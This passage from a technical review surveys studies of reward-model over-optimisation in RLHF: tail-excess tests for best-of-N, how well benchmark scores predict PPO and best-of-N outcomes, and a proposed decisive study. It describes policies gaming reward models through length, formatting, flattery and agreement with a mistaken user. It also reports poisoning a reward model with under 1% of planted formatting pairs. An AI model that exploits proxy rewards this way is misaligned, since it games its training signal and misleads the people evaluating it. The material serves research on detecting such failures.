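Whether Q(u) falls at the top depends on what a very high score implies about quality. The table shows the probability that a response with a given score is correct in a simple case where half of all responses are correct, the true reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and the reward model adds an independent error to the true reward.

| Distribution of errors | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 20 |
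|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (light tail) | 82% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tail) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tail) | 75% | 68% | 55% |

A wrong response needs an error of 20 to score 20, while a correct one needs an error of 19. If the errors are normal, an error of 20 is far less likely than one of 19, so a response that scores 20 is almost certainly correct. If they are Laplace, each extra point makes an error less likely by the same factor, so scores above 1 provide no further information. If they are heavy-tailed, errors of 19 and 20 are almost equally likely, so the probability that the response is correct returns towards 50%. Best-of-N therefore keeps improving with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually loses its gains with heavy-tailed errors.

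In simulations with strongly heavy-tailed errors, a stronger correlation between score and true reward delayed the downturn but did not prevent it. For the heaviest tail tested, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32.

Even normally distributed errors can be harmful if they vary more for bad responses than for good ones. The highest scores then come mostly from bad responses with large positive errors, and best-of-N can end up worse than random selection. In one simulation where this caused a downturn, the score still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. Real reward models might have errors like this if, for instance, they gave low scores to plainly written wrong answers but high scores to polished ones.

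### A test for the top-scored responses

Gui and colleagues propose a statistic called tail excess, the average true reward of the top-scored responses minus the average for all responses:

tail excess = average of Q(u) above quantile τ − average of Q(u) overall

A negative tail excess means the top-scored responses are worse than average. Tail excess uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it. But it depends on τ. In the example above, it is +0.22 for the top 10% of responses but −0.32 for the top 1%. Best-of-N mostly draws on the top 1/N of the ranking, so a tester who plans to use N = 100 needs to examine roughly the top 1%. That requires hundreds of responses per prompt, or many prompts, and a way to check which responses are correct.

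The researchers applied the test to PPE, a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. They evaluated 13 reward models on five tasks, covering maths, science, general knowledge, code and following instructions. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four top-scored responses were correct at least as often as the average response. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

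| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess | Best N | Loss in accuracy from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 16.5 points |

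Only Eurus-7B had a statistically clear rise and fall in accuracy. For four of the others, accuracy was highest at N = 1, so any selection by score made the results worse. These six reward models also ranked pairs of programs little better than chance, or worse. An ordinary accuracy test on code would have shown the problem, so they are not examples of a good reward model with a hidden defect among its highest-scoring programs.

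The wrong programs that scored highest look like products of a shortcut. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more of them had valid syntax, a description of the function and some explanation outside the code. This is only a correlation, since Gui and colleagues didn't vary these features separately. The researchers also included a rule that scores responses only by length, and its tail excess was negative on all five tasks.

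Accuracy also declined in one test on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with 256 answers to each. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model saw both question and answer, there was no statistically clear decline. When it saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points by N = 256. This answer-only test also placed the answer in the user's message instead of the assistant's. When the researchers restored the usual format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", there was no longer a clear decline. The unusual format, rather than the missing question, may therefore have caused much of the failure. A simple preference for longer answers can't explain it, because the top-scored answers in the unusual format were shorter than the rest.

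### Does the test help to choose N?

Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each combination of task and reward model in half. They used one half to calculate tail excess and choose a limit on N, and the other to test whether the limit helped. Of the 130 halves, nine showed a clear benefit from a limit, eight of them on MBPP+. Tail excess identified these cases with an AUC of 0.983. Pairwise ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972, and the difference isn't statistically significant. The spread of the top scores, which requires no correctness labels, did worse than guessing.

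On the six combinations with negative tail excess, limiting N raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 samples. A softer rule, which sometimes picks lower-scored responses, raised it by about the same amount. Across all 65 combinations, the limit raised accuracy by less than one point.

The rarity of downturns here doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' results. Many of their proxies were tiny, and they tested up to N = 60,000, or 10 nats. The PPE pools stop at N = 32, or 2.5 nats, and the maths pools stop at 4.5 nats. Gui and colleagues prove that results from a pool of responses can't rule out a decline at larger N, since a defect in a small enough share of responses would hardly affect the results at smaller N. The PPE and maths results also measure only correctness, so a reward model that selected longer and more flattering correct answers would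 show no downturn.

The results also depend on which policy wrote the responses. For Eurus-7B on MBPP+, tail excess was +0.130 on responses from Llama 3 8B but −0.127 on responses from Claude 3 Haiku. A reward model that passes this test on the reference policy's responses could therefore fail it later in reinforcement learning.

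## Do test results predict over-optimisation?

A developer with twenty candidate reward models rarely has the resources to train a policy against each one, so tests that need little compute would be very useful if they predicted how the policies would turn out. A test might predict how good the trained policy will be, how badly it will over-optimise, or which features it will exaggerate, but success at one doesn't imply success at the others. For example, a benchmark could correctly predict that two reward models will produce equally accurate policies without showing that one policy will turn every answer into a numbered list.

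### The quality of the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping a different share of the labels in the training data for each. They treated one model's scores as the true reward and the other nine models as proxies, then repeated this with each of the ten in turn, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured accuracy as the share of RewardBench comparisons on which the proxy agreed with the true reward. They then optimised a policy against the proxy and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

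share of possible gain = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π* is a policy optimised in the same way against the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this kind of training. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

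The 90 pairs reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 90 separate models would. Also, flipping labels at random makes a reward model noisier without teaching it to favour lists or flattery. The correlations may therefore not apply to reward models that differ mainly in the shortcuts they have learned.

The difference between best-of-N and PPO is clearer when the results are split by subject. For maths, accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results but only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO. This is plausible because PPO updates a single policy on all the prompts, whereas best-of-N makes a separate choice for each.

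Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a stronger relationship for best-of-N. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the chosen responses on seven tasks. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Choosing from 16 responses is also light optimisation, with a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats.

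The same researchers trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised this average to about 60 if they suited the policy. A low benchmark score was therefore somewhat predictive of a poor result, but above a certain level a higher score made little difference. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024.

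Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did much worse in PPO because they were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. Performance also dropped when a reward model was trained on different prompts from the policy. Changing β from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't remove the gap.

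The best-of-N experiment used responses from the same Tulu model and showed no comparable problem. This suggests that the mismatched reward models could rank the starting policy's responses well enough, and that their errors mattered only once training had changed the policy. If so, a test on the starting policy's responses would have missed these errors.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues (2025), cited by Malik and colleagues, found that how much a reward model's scores vary across a policy's responses to a prompt affects how well training works. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score gives the policy little to learn from.

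Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, designed PPE, the dataset behind the tail-excess results, so that its tasks could stand in for a full training run. Robustness tests also provide some evidence. Wu and colleagues trained reward models to be more robust to the kinds of changes in reWordBench, and outputs produced with these models won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs produced with a standard reward model. The improvement was modest, since 50% would mean no difference.

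### The degree of over-optimisation

A policy can peak long before training stops and still end up better than it started. The PPO results from *RewardBench 2* can't show this decline because they use the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would count as a success.

Accuracy would be enough to predict over-optimisation if a reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise. As the previous section showed, a fixed share of each gain in proxy reward would then be real, and the true reward would never fall. That share depends only on how often the model ranks random pairs correctly:

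real share of the gain = cos²(π × accuracy)

Here π is the mathematical constant, not the policy. At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the gain is real. The real share rises to half at 75% accuracy and to about 90% at 90% accuracy.

Wen and colleagues tested this prediction on their reward models and found clear exceptions. When they used the model trained on unflipped labels as the true reward, the true reward hardly fell as N grew, but when they used a model trained with 15% of the labels flipped, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. Some pairs in the two groups had similar accuracy, so accuracy couldn't have distinguished them.

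In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models with 44 million parameters on identical data. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the training examples. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts preferences it hasn't seen. The model with the worst validation loss did not over-optimise under best-of-N, while some with lower losses did.

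Five models are too few to show that validation loss is useless, and their losses differed only slightly. But the example shows that auditing the training data can't be enough, since an audit would have given all five models the same result.

When Coste and colleagues ran PPO against the five models' average score, the variance between the models' scores rose to almost three times its starting value. A developer can measure this disagreement on the policy's own responses without human labels. However, this measurement won't reveal a shortcut that all the models share, because they could agree on a wrong score.

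#### Sixteen ways to build a test

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kinds of test best predict over-optimisation. They had 14 reward models, some of them process reward models, select from 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH-500. They fitted one curve to the proxy reward, g, and another to the true reward, f, which they measured by whether the selected answer was correct. Their measure of over-optimisation is the area between the curves, divided by the area under the true-reward curve:

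γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, as in the curves by Gao and colleagues. If the two curves coincide, γ is 0.

A high γ can mean that the true reward fell, which is over-optimisation in the usual sense, or just that it rose more slowly than the proxy reward. Suppose the true reward follows x(1 − 0.2x) and the proxy reward follows x(1 − 0.1x). With 1,024 answers, x reaches 2.4, and the true reward doesn't peak until x = 2.5. The true reward is still rising at the end of the experiment, yet γ is 0.24.

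The researchers then built 16 tests from the same problems, varying where the right and wrong answers came from and how many there were. The table shows seven of them. The last two columns, one for each of two policies, give r², the share of the variation in γ between reward models that the test score accounts for.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Reward model succeeds if | r², maths policy | r², general policy |
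|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 before preference training | The right answer wins | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 before preference training | The right answer wins | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | The right answer wins | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | The right answer beats all three | 0.21 | 0.07 |
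| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three by randomly chosen models | The right answer beats all three | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | Every right answer beats every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | Scored by the share of the nine pairs it gets right | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The first test, in RewardBench's maths section, predicts almost nothing about over-optimisation. The human solutions average 219 tokens and skip steps, while the GPT-4 answers are much longer, so a reward model can score well without checking the maths. Kim and colleagues recommend making right and wrong answers as similar as possible apart from correctness, comparing several of each, and collecting them from many different models.

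Three versions of one wrong answer, each in a different style, predicted γ much less well than three wrong answers from different models. The three versions share the same mathematical error, so the test covers fewer errors, and the outcome measures only correctness. The result shows that style variations predict mathematical errors poorly. Behavioural probes also vary the style of a response, but this result doesn't show whether such variations predict changes in style.

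The highest values of r² are probably somewhat too high. The tests and the measurement of γ both use MATH-500 problems, and Wen and colleagues found that correlations tend to weaken when the test prompts differ from those used to evaluate the policy. Picking the best of 16 tests on the same 14 reward models also favours a test that fits them by chance. With 14 models, the 95% interval around an r² of 0.94 runs from about 0.83 to 0.98. However, the large differences in the table are unlikely to be due to chance, because they appear for both policies.

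Kim and colleagues also found that the tests that best predicted γ weren't the best at predicting PPO results. One test had an r² above 0.83 with PPO performance. Another had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO performance. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. The evidence is thin, though. If all 14 reward models went into the comparison, the interval around 0.74 runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.91, so the two tests may predict PPO performance equally well.

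Their recommended design did less well outside maths. With nine reward models and best-of-16, it predicted results on code better than RewardBench or RM-Bench. On safety, its rank correlation with the results was above 0.6, but its r² wasn't statistically significant. RM-Bench's safety scores had a strong negative correlation with the results, so choosing the reward model with the best score would have tended to make the selected responses worse. GPT-4o-mini judged those responses, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

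Which test pairs are most useful also depends on how hard the policy will optimise. Wen and colleagues grouped responses by true reward and found that pairs of middling and poor responses best predicted best-of-N results, while pairs of excellent and middling responses best predicted PPO results. PPO pushed the policy further, so more of the training involved using the reward model to compare good responses with one another. Tail excess, which examines only the top-scored responses, applies the same idea to best-of-N with a large N.

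### Which features the policy exaggerates

None of the tests so far identifies which feature a policy will exploit. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied this by planting a preference in a reward model and tracing its effect on the policy. They removed every response containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had the formatting and the other was the same response without it. They measured the resulting preference with 200 counterfactual pairs for each feature.

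| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Skew rate for bold type | Skew rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Bold type and lists were planted in separate reward models here. Another model had both, with 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs, and skew rates of 83% and 80% respectively. The original dataset had fewer than 72,000 pairs, so 0.70% was at most about 500 pairs.

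The researchers first used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst of the five as a training pair. They did this with four reward models: one with no planted preference, one that favoured bold type, one that favoured lists and one that favoured both. The model that favoured bold type increased the policy's use of it more than the one with no planted preference did, and the model that favoured both bold type and lists increased the use of both.

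The reward models differed only in the planted data, so this is good evidence that a preference in the reward model causes a change in the policy. But the policy trained with the unplanted reward model also used more lists than before, even though that reward model's skew rate for lists was 51%. A tester who treated 50% as safe would have predicted no change.

There are at least two possible explanations. With 200 pairs, the true skew rate could be as high as 58%, and optimisation can amplify a small preference. Or the reward model may have given higher scores to longer or more thorough answers, which tend to contain lists. Counterfactual pairs remove those associated features, which can still appear in the policy's own responses. The covariance formula in the previous section allows for this kind of indirect increase.

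Zhang and colleagues also tested methods in which the policy keeps writing new responses for the reward model to score. These runs started from a model that used less bold type and fewer lists. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts increased formatting about as much as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and further rounds increased it more. PPO also increased formatting more than ordinary DPO did. Iterative DPO increased formatting even with the reward model trained on 0.35% of bold pairs, whose skew rate was only 66%. However, the researchers didn't repeat these runs with the unplanted reward model, so some of the increase might have happened without a planted preference.

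Benchmark accuracy would not have revealed the difference between such reward models. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to ignore formatting. The ordinary model had skew rates of 89% for bold type and 92.5% for lists, compared with 50.5% and 53% for the other model. Their average accuracies on RewardBench were 84.5% and 85.7% respectively. The researchers had left out pairs in which only one response had the formatting, but these made up only about one in twenty pairs in the chat section.

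#### Why the largest preference may not matter most

A policy can only exploit a feature that it produces at least occasionally. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for triple spaces between words, which the reference policy writes once in a billion responses, and 0.3 points for a list, which it writes 10% of the time. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of triple spacing by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but still uses it only once in 45,000 responses, while it uses lists 69% of the time. A real training run would probably never sample the triple spaces, so the policy couldn't learn that they earn a bonus. Ranking the two features by their effect on the score would put triple spacing first, even though the policy exploits lists far more often.

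The feature that optimisation exaggerates can also depend on the method. Coste and colleagues published answers to the question of which airport is closest to Seattle. Best-of-12,500 with a single reward model chose a short answer with a garbled claim about flights from San Francisco. The policy trained with PPO gave a long answer that repeatedly called the airport "a major hub". The researchers conclude that the reward model seems to have learned to favour long answers regardless of content. Best-of-N showed this less clearly because it could only choose among the original policy's responses, few of which would have been so long and repetitive.

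The test by Shapira and colleagues in the previous section predicted the direction of a change, but only for agreement with a mistaken user under best-of-N.

### What a decisive study would do

The experiments with many reward models measured general quality or correctness. The planted-bias experiments tracked particular features, but in only a few reward models whose biases were known in advance. A decisive study would run a full suite of probes on many reward models, publish a prediction for each feature, and only then optimise several policies against each reward model.

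For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the probe results give a simple prediction. If b is the effect of one unit of a feature φ on the score, measured with counterfactual pairs, then

predicted change in φ = b × Var(φ) / β

The variance comes from the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, so the formula accounts for how often the policy produces the feature. The rival prediction is Cov(φ, r) / β, from the previous section, which needs no counterfactual pairs and includes the effects of everything that accompanies the feature. If the rival prediction did better, counterfactual pairs would still show what the reward model responds to, but a developer who only wanted to know how the policy would change would not need them. Both predictions are approximations that are most reliable when β is large, so the study should test several values of β.

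The comparison should be between reward models, one feature at a time. If nearly all policies' answers become longer during training, a test that always predicts longer answers will usually be right about the direction. A useful test must predict which reward models will lengthen answers most. Zhang and colleagues' formatting results show why this matters, because even the unplanted reward model increased the use of lists.

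The reward models should also have preferences in opposite directions, and published tests could help select them. Zhang and colleagues found that FsfairX chose the version with bold type in 95.5% of pairs but the version with emojis in only 15%. OffsetBias, a reward model fine-tuned from FsfairX to reduce other biases, chose lists in 84% of pairs, compared with 68.5% for FsfairX. These results would predict that a policy trained on FsfairX uses more bold type and fewer emojis, and that one trained on OffsetBias uses more lists than one trained on FsfairX.

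The study would need about 29 reward models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual changes. With 17, the number in the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, the true correlation would have to be at least 0.63 for the same chance of detection. Planting preferences of known size, some for common features and some for rare ones, would help separate how strongly a reward model favours a feature from how easily a policy finds it.

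Measuring the true reward is harder, because the judge must not share the biases under test. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs, and the versions with links and with emojis in 87% each. AlpacaEval, one of the seven tasks in the best-of-N experiment by Malik and colleagues, uses GPT-4 as its judge, so it could reward a policy for exploiting the same preferences. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem but don't measure style. The study would therefore need human judges who assess content separately from presentation, at least for a sample of responses from several points in training.

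Compute is probably the main obstacle. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Best-of-N can reuse the same answers for every reward model, but PPO needs a new run each time. Thirty reward models, three policies and two random seeds would require 180 runs, even with a single value of β. A smaller experiment could use best-of-N for all thirty reward models and PPO only for those on which the rival predictions differ most.
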